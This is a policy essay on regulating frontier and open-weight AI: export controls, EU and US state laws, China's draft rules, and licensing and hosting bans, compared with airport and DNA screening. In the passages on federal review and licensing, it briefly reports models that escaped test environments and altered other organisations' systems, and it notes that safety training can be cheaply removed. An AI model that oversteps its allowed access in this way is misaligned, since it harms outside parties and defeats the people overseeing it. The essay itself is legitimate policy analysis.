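Voluntary standards have been most useful as drafts for legislation. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models need to know which abilities to test for, when to test, and how a company should respond to a bad result. Companies and researchers worked out early answers in the policies that followed METR's proposal. METR (2025) published a template for a company framework in November, drawing mainly on the European Union's code of practice, and also on a Californian law and METR's own review of existing company policies. By then, company policies and laws used much the same terms. A legislature that copies rules several companies already follow can be fairly sure the rules are workable, and those companies have less reason to oppose the law.

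Standards can also change what people regard as normal. In 2023, it was normal for a developer to publish weights without testing them for dangerous abilities. By December 2026, a leading open-weight developer had promised to test its models without their filters and to withhold some models. A competitor that refuses to do the same now has to explain why to customers and officials, which is a mild penalty but more than it faced before.

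The sceptic is right that some developers will not adopt safeguards, but the number of holdouts isn't fixed. Only a handful of organisations can train a frontier model, so a standard that all of them adopted would cover every such model, at least for a while. Voluntary standards work less well for open-weight models, because people can download whatever the least careful capable developer publishes. All four of the main Chinese publishers have accepted some restriction on at least one model or on future releases. None has stopped publishing altogether, and their promises don't affect the copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that people already have.

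A voluntary standard also does not bind a developer that chooses not to adopt it. It constrains a company less when the company runs short of money, falls behind a rival or changes its leadership. 刘 (2026), writing about DeepSeek in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, asks whether a company's own promises will survive a conflict with its commercial interests.

Amodei evidently does not think company promises are enough either. When he announced Anthropic's delay, he asked for a law that would require independent testing and let regulators block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Such a law would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic, which gives him a commercial reason to want it. Under the race model, a careful developer would also have reason to ask for it, because a company can take precautions without falling behind if it knows its rivals must take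 them too.

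## What governments can enforce, and where

The law that Amodei asked for would bind developers who never agreed to it. To enforce it, officials would need someone they could inspect, fine or order to stop. Before a model reaches its user, companies make the chips, data centres house them, a developer trains the model, a hosting site may distribute its weights, and a business may build a product on it. Most of these are companies with addresses and bank accounts, which makes them much easier to find than a person who runs a private copy.

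### Chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and chip shipments are harder to hide than computer files. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Export controls are only one reason for that gap, but they make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

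Smugglers get around the controls by falsifying shipping papers. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors in about eight months. At around $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 processors.

Export controls limit who gets the chips but not what a permitted buyer does with them. Gomes would like future chips to keep a verifiable record of the training they do and to limit large jobs that lack such a record. He concedes that older chips and civil liberties both pose problems for this plan. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that every chip maker would have to take part, since anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance would buy from the company that refused. He added that gamers'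 graphics processors can also train models, and that volunteers could pool them over the internet.

Pooling home computers is a more serious problem for controls on small models than for controls on frontier ones, because machines that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

### Data centres and cloud providers

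Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers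 must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted company.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 processors. Running at 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for training, 750 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A developer with only that much rented computing power could not keep up with the frontier. But eight processors are enough to run Kimi K3, so even a restricted company could still rent the hardware to run a model that is already public. The rule also would not reduce how much computing power a criminal gang in an unrestricted country can rent.

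A restricted company might rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, or rent through a company whose real owner is hard to trace. The ownership checks make this harder, and the rule counts linked data centres together.

The rule is also open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

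### Developers under European and state law

Most new AI laws place their duties on the developer.

| Rule | What it covers | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Cheap modifications, and copies people already have |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Developers write their own safety frameworks |
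| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
| US voluntary review | Frontier models, by unpublished criteria | None in law, though export controls are a threat | Open-weight models |
| China's draft export rules | Models above 10²⁶ operations or two trillion weights, or in the world's top ten | Refusal of a licence, and existing penalties for illegal exports | Online services, and easier licensing for open source |

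The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every developer must publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, and order the developer to change it or withdraw it from the European market.

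These duties apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including as a download. Open-weight developers can avoid some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. Legally, Moonshot and DeepSeek could therefore be required to do the same safety work as OpenAI. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, and withdrawing a model would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

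Gomes identifies another gap. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. Researchers have undone a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20, so a person who removes a model's refusals does not legally become a developer.

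California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a promise that used to be voluntary has some legal force. The company still decides what to promise, and can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's law is similar, and Illinois also has a law on frontier AI. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

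### What Washington can switch off

The US federal government's safety review for frontier models is voluntary. In August 2026, Hess reported that the review would leave out open-weight models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). MacCarthy believes that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which feared a ban on Chinese models.

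MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, finds the exemption hard to defend. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt that version from the same tests. He also calls the review "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls.

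That threat is credible. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, and the government never published the order.

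The episode shows how completely a government can control a closed model whose developer is within its jurisdiction. About two weeks after Fable returned, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights. Once people had downloaded them, the US government could not have switched off their copies by sending a letter. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right choke points (scarce inputs or services that many developers need).

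The Biden administration accepted this limit in January 2025, when it introduced a rule that controlled exports of the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights, as a forum post also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

Customers can also get around limits on closed models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop their subsidiaries from buying the services. OpenAI later suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. It could suspend them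 only because they had accounts.

### Why computing thresholds go out of date

Legislators often define a frontier model by the computation used to train it. Developers can estimate this before training starts, and a high threshold exempts small companies. But training computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes a less accurate one as training methods improve.

If better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, then matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, which is below California's threshold. Some capable models are already below the legal thresholds. Epoch AI's figures imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is under the EU's threshold, although the model scores far above GPT-4, which is over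 it. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 puts that model below California's threshold too.

Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of a large model processes each piece of text. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that counting training operations makes such models look weaker than they are.

Training thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model. A user can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the successful attempt. Kimi K3 completed the British institute's simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If that rate held and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. The chance could be lower on a real network, where defenders might notice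 the first failures.

Lowering the threshold would cover a larger number of capable models, but also more harmless ones. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. To do so, officials must learn what the model can do, which they may not know until after its release.

### China's draft export rules

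The most important developers of downloadable models are Chinese, and Beijing can enforce rules on them more easily than Washington or Brussels can. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The proposal would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订* (2026), an article by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposed bans include AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

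The weights of the strongest general models would fall in the licensed group. A model needs to meet only one of the draft's three tests, but each test has weaknesses. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ training operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights. A developer could stay just under two trillion by making its next model slightly smaller.

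The remaining test covers any model that ranks in the world's top ten on measures including overall performance, specialised abilities and amount of use. It could cover many models, because rankings differ and the draft does not specify which to use. GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, but it is too small to meet the other tests. It would probably need a licence only if officials counted it among the top ten.

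However, the draft may not stop companies from publishing weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. If officials granted those licences readily, the best Chinese models would remain downloadable. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have an incentive to release new models before the rules become final.

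Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or website. This exemption is less of a safety problem than the one for open source, because the company running the service can filter requests and close accounts.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, a provision that ChinaTalk suggests may be aimed at open releases. The Chinese government is therefore collecting information about what leaves the country before it decides what to restrict.

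The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Either motive might lead officials to hold back dangerous weights, but officials who mainly want an advantage over other countries would have less reason to worry about the same model being misused inside China.

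### Licensing and its critics

A government could go further and require a licence to train or release any powerful model. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that June in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, it would have to watch smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. They noted that image-recognition training had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and that a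 developer had trained the Falcon language model on 384 processors in two months, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan were right that training costs would fall, and a licence for every model at GPT-4's level would by now cover a large number of developers. But Falcon was never close to the frontier, where training is still far more expensive. If the licensing threshold rises with the frontier, a regulator has to watch only a handful of companies and very large data centres. That threshold would no longer cover older abilities once they became cheap to build, so licensing works better when a dangerous ability first appears than after it spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the few years gained as a small benefit, but the size of the benefit depends on how people use those years.

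They also warned that licensing would entrench a few companies. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one security flaw affects all of them, and a few developers decide what chatbots may say. Howard put this concern more strongly, arguing that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, so preventing misuse would require limiting the public to a restricted service. The companies with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. People who wanted that power would try to steal the weights or take over the companies and the licensing board.

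A licence could be impossible to enforce and also create a monopoly if honest companies obeyed it and criminals did not. But Howard's argument depends on how strict the licence is. A regulator could require safety tests and license anyone who passed, including developers of open-weight models. This would add costs that large companies can bear more easily, but it would not confine the technology to them. A rule against publishing any frontier weights would come much closer to what Howard feared.

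Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development, arguing that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. That argument has become harder to defend since he made it in 2023, because Muse Spark and OpenAI's experimental model both interfered with other organisations' systems during testing, which is part of development.

Drug regulation is the usual model for licensing, since a company must run trials before it can sell a medicine. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, think that simply copying this system would be a poor fit for the risks of frontier AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that U.S. free-speech rights may protect some algorithms and outputs but do not rule out regulation. It also concludes that the government must define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech,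 but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### Hosting sites and a ban on open weights

A safety test accomplishes little if a model that fails it stays available. MacCarthy therefore wants to ban open-weight models that fail, though he thinks banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea. Users normally download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The failed model would still circulate underground, but most companies and ordinary users would avoid it. MacCarthy compares this with laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments keep even though criminals break them.

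He quotes the reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view. Peng says that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

Peng is right about determined users, but he leaves out the hardware. Someone who gets Kimi K3 through a file-sharing network still needs to buy eight data-centre processors or find a company willing to rent them out. A hosting and cloud ban would therefore make it considerably harder to run a very large model. It would do little to stop people from running a model small enough for a home computer, since they would only need to download it once. If smaller models keep gaining the abilities of larger ones within a year or so, the ban would have to take effect early to do much good.

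Companies outside the reach of American law could also keep hosting a banned model. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem and hopes that international cooperation, particularly with China, can solve it. He would make safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, partly to give China a reason to cooperate.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. The answers depend on whom the ban covers. A ban on publishing would bind only domestic developers. A ban on hosting would require sites to recognise forbidden models, including copies that users had renamed, compressed or merged with others. A ban on cloud use would require providers to find out what their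 customers were running on rented machines. A ban on possession would cover private copies, but enforcing it thoroughly would mean searching people's computers.

A ban on only American models could also be self-defeating. An article in Just Security argues that it would steer the world towards Chinese open-weight models. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. For many governments, downloading a model is also the only realistic way to run a strong one of their own. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have the processors that AI needs. The other countries would have little reason to join a ban that left them dependent on American or Chinese services.

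Gomes's main argument is that restrictions push people towards unsupervised systems. If a government closes the legal route without offering another, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools. He cites the research firm Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

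The smuggling cases show that some demand moves elsewhere, but not how much. The Gartner figure counts organisations where anyone broke the rules, so it would be the same whether one employee in a hundred did so or nearly all of them. Those employees also mostly wanted help with their work, and a person planning an attack may behave differently. Gomes expects a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, to keep more of this activity visible to auditors, but he accepts that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave. He would rather let developers publish weights and build the safeguards into the chips that run them.

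### Businesses and private users

A business that puts a model into a product is usually easy to find. Customers can sue it and regulators can inspect it, wherever the weights came from. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes. A hospital that uses a downloaded model therefore has good reason to check it and add filters. These rules cover a large share of everyday use, but they do not affect someone who has no product or customers.

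Meta's experience shows how hard it is for a developer to enforce a licence once others have a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial research only. Someone posted them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to some websites, but copies kept spreading. The licence for Llama 2, released that July, allowed most commercial use but banned military use, among other things. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an earlier Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said they had no permission, but it had no technical means of switching off their copy and little prospect of suing them successfully in China.

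A state has more power over private users than Meta did. It can prosecute someone who uses a model to commit fraud, and may seize their computer. Fear of punishment probably deters some people. But police usually learn about a private copy only after someone has used it in a crime. Acting that late is tolerable for fraud but a very poor way to deal with a pandemic.

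## Airport screening and other imperfect checks

Laws and voluntary standards for AI both leave gaps. Defenders of safeguards often answer that airport screening does too, and that few people want to abolish it. Airport checkpoints miss many weapons, but they cover nearly every passenger on a commercial flight. AI safeguards also miss things, but sceptics' main complaint is that some developers face no checks at all. Luggage transferred between airlines and orders for synthetic DNA are closer comparisons.

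### Covert tests of checkpoints

In 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials familiar with the results who were cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015).

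The department's Inspector General tested the checkpoints again in 2017. A source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark" (Fortune, 2017), and CBS News put the rate above 70% (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*, 2017). DHS OIG's unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms that the tests found weaknesses but gives no rate, so the public percentages come from leaks. The earlier round was also small, at 70 tests, but checkpoints that usually work would be very unlikely to fail 67 of them by chance.

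The testers did not need unusual skill to get through either. In 2017 the Inspector General used secretaries and other office staff as testers, according to Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. Techdirt's *TSA* quotes the Inspector General as saying that the testers in a round he reported on in September 2015 had no special knowledge or training.

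However, a miss rate leaves out the people who are deterred from trying. Suppose that 100 people a year would carry a weapon onto a plane if nobody checked, and that screening catches one attempt in five. If the risk of prison deters 90 of them, ten people try and eight succeed. The miss rate is 80%, but there are 92% fewer weapons on planes than there would be without checks.

Those numbers are invented, and covert tests cannot provide the real ones. Unlike a tester, a real attacker who is caught goes to prison and may expose the rest of a group. A plot may also need several people to get through. If three people must each carry something past screeners who miss 80% of attempts, and their chances are independent, all three succeed only about half the time.

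Deterrence depends on the risk that attackers expect, so news of failed tests could weaken it. Even a miss rate of zero would not prove that screening was useful, since nobody might have been planning an attack. A better measure is the number of attacks before and after screening began.

### Hijackings before and after 1973

The US government ordered airlines to search all passengers and their carry-on bags electronically by 5 January 1973. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts eight hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, including failed attempts, and 124 from 1968 to 1972, or about 25 a year. Between January 1973 and September 1976 there were 11, or about three a year.

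Other changes around the same time may also have reduced hijackings. Before 1972, most hijackers mainly wanted free transport to Cuba, and in February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish them. American courts had started to impose long sentences, averaging almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974. Hijackers had made 18 attempts to get a ransom and a parachute, but only one succeeded, and these attempts had stopped by the end of 1972. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from about 35 a year to about 15, so a worldwide fad may have been ending.

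Landes tried to separate these causes statistically. He used quarterly data to estimate how the number of hijackings changed with the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture, and the length of sentences. He then forecast how many hijackings would have occurred from 1973 onwards without mandatory screening, using equations based only on earlier years and assuming that the chance of capture stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. The equations predicted 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred, though the upper figure in his written summary is 67.

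He credited about 55% of the reduction to the prospect of being stopped before boarding, and the rest to a higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. The treaty with Cuba explains part of that higher chance, but screening probably helped too, because crews had more reason to think that a hijacker who had passed through a checkpoint was bluffing about a weapon.

To test whether hijacking was a fad, Landes added the number of foreign hijackings to his equations. He estimated that a fad half as strong from 1968 to 1972 would have meant 15% to 19% fewer American hijackings, while an 80% chance of capture throughout those years, instead of the average of 45%, would have meant 55% to 63% fewer. American penalties also had no clear effect on hijackings abroad, as one would expect if they deterred American hijackings and the link was not just a coincidence.

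This is fairly good evidence that screening worked, though the exact number is doubtful, because about half of the quarters in the data had no hijackings and the forecast describes conditions that nobody could observe. Screening was also expensive. Landes put the extra cost at $194 million in 1974 dollars, which was about 26 cents per passenger, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. These figures don't count the time that passengers spent in queues.

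### What terrorists did instead

Many of the hijackers in Landes's data wanted a flight to Cuba, for which kidnapping was a poor substitute. Terrorists who want hostages or publicity have more alternatives to hijacking. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied them using quarterly counts of each kind of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. In their statistical model, the number of attacks of one kind can depend on earlier attacks of every kind. They then looked for shifts when governments introduced new policies.

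Research found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, which they were designed to prevent, and incidents involving diplomats, but that other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Some of the people stopped by screening apparently switched to other kinds of attack.

Whether the exchange made the world safer depends on how much harm each kind of attack did. According to the NSF, an American science funder, Sandler concluded that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have led to fewer recorded incidents but greater human harm. Public Safety Canada, a government department, accepts in a research summary that metal detectors reduce hijackings but warns of this kind of substitution. It also says that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the drop in hijackings than for any drop in terrorism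 overall.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Terrorists may be unusually determined, so ordinary crime offers a useful comparison. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The review looked for displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, where crime falls in places or forms the project did not target. This may happen because offenders don't know exactly where the new protection ends, or because they decide that crime in general has become too much trouble.

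*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down the results by the kind of change offenders might have made. Several evaluations checked for more than one kind.

| What might change | Number of checks | Signs of displacement | Signs that benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
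| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found some sign of displacement, however small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison of sizes, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the reduction in crime, so the projects still had an overall benefit.

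The overall totals, often quoted to show that benefits spread as often as crime is displaced, depend on the checks for changes of place. In the remaining checks, displacement appeared in 28% and spreading benefits in only 17%. Switching from a closed AI model to an open-weight one is a change of method, which researchers checked for only 49 times.

Researchers may also miss some displacement, because offenders can move to places with no comparable data or take up crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The displacement they do find depends heavily on the offender. Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for another target or learn a new skill. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket has hired a guard will rarely travel to a distant one. When Swedish authorities introduced new identity checks against cheque fraud, the fraud fell sharply, and researchers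 found no sign of displacement to the other crimes they considered likely.

These results are evidence against the sceptic's assumption that nearly everyone blocked by a safeguard will go elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about AI users, because people tend to move to crimes that are close by and familiar, and one chatbot works much like another. Someone refused by a closed model can try an open-weight model on a hosting site within minutes, if they know that it exists and will help. Running a large model privately takes much more effort, which should deter many more people.

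### A careful airline and a careless one

Airport checkpoints protect a plane from the passengers who pass through them, but a plane also carries luggage from other airlines. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give the example of the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Someone had checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta. The bag then passed through Frankfurt and London, where by their account nobody inspected it. Pan Am's safety therefore depended on the care other companies took.

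Kunreuther and Heal ask when an airline in this position would pay to screen the bags it checks in. In their simplest case there are two identical airlines:

- *L* is the loss if a bomb destroys a plane.
- *p* is the chance that an airline without screening loads a bomb that destroys its own plane.
- *q* is the chance that an airline without screening accepts a bomb that then transfers to the other airline and destroys that plane.
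- *c* is the cost of screening.

Screening completely removes the danger posed by an airline's own customers but does nothing about transferred bags, which nobody has time to check. A second bomb on the same plane causes no further loss.

If the other airline screens its bags, an airline faces danger only from its own bags, and screening them removes an expected loss of *pL*. Screening is worth buying if *c* < *pL*. If the other airline does not screen, a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway, with probability *q*. Screening then helps only when that does not happen, so it is worth buying only if *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

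Suppose that *L* = 1,000, *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 80. Screening is worth 100 to an airline whose partner screens but only 70 to an airline whose partner doesn't. The cost of 80 falls between the two. Each airline's total expected costs are:

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A 80, B 80 | A 380, B 100 |
| A does not screen | A 100, B 380 | A 370, B 370 |

If both airlines screen, each pays 80, and neither stops because stopping would raise its cost to 100. If neither screens, each expects to lose 370, and neither starts because screening alone would raise that to 380. Both arrangements are stable, although the second costs each airline more than four times as much. Two airlines that don't screen may therefore still care about bombs, since each would screen if it could count on the other to do so.

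In the race between AI developers, a team could gain by secretly cutting its precautions even when its rival was careful. An airline would not gain by skipping screening when its partner screens. It needs confidence that its partner will screen, and a small incentive can be enough. In this example, any fine above 10 for not screening would make screening worthwhile for an airline even if its partner did not screen. Both would then screen, neither would pay the fine, and each would save 290.

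With three airlines, one company's decision can change what the others do. Keep the same figures, and suppose that a dangerous transferred bag is equally likely to go to either of the other airlines. Kunreuther and Heal's formulas then give these results:

1. When nobody screens, each airline expects to lose about 350. Airline A would pay about 358 if it screened alone, so it has no reason to start.
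2. Suppose a regulator or a worried board makes A start anyway. Airline B now faces transferred bombs only from airline C. B's expected cost is 230 if it screens and 235 if it does not, so B starts too.
3. C now has two careful partners. Its cost is 80 with screening and 100 without, so C also starts.

A loses about 8 by going first, but ends up paying 80 instead of 350 once the others follow. Getting the others to follow is called tipping, and it sometimes takes more than one company. If screening cost 90, B would not follow A, and two airlines would have to start before the third found it worthwhile. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to persuade, so a regulator with limited money need not pay everyone.

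Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could also persuade each other to screen bags. Their trade association could require screening, and members could refuse bags from any airline that did not comply. Similarly, a company that hosts AI models could accept them only from developers who had tested them. This would work best if the host was too important for developers to ignore.

In the model, a careless airline risks its own plane, so it has a reason to screen once its partners do. The model leaves out an important problem for AI, which is that a developer whose system helps somebody commit fraud usually loses very little, because the victims are strangers. If *p* is close to zero for the developer, then *pL* is small and good behaviour by others will not persuade it to take precautions. Something else, such as liability, a fine, or the loss of customers, has to make carelessness expensive.

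### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, and some have screened orders voluntarily for years. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening procedure.

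Other suppliers do not screen. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, calls the consortium's arrangement "largely an honor system". He explains that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. His explanation is plausible, though he works for a supplier that does screen and would benefit if competitors had to screen too.

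The share of suppliers that screen is less clear. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The goals are for more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets suggest that the industry has not yet reached those levels. The share of companies that screen may also differ from the share of orders screened, since a few large suppliers could handle most of the trade.

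They also aim to keep malicious buyers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. If buyers don't know who screens, each attempt carries some risk, and careful companies give some protection even to customers of careless ones. Open-weight AI provides much less of this uncertainty, because anyone can download a model and test privately whether it will help.

The US government has moved slowly from advice to requirements on nucleic acid screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to revised guidance in 2023. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff was still asking the White House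 in a letter whether a new version existed (Ossoff 2026).

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has verified, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The agency will also test suppliers covertly, as the Inspector General tested airports. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

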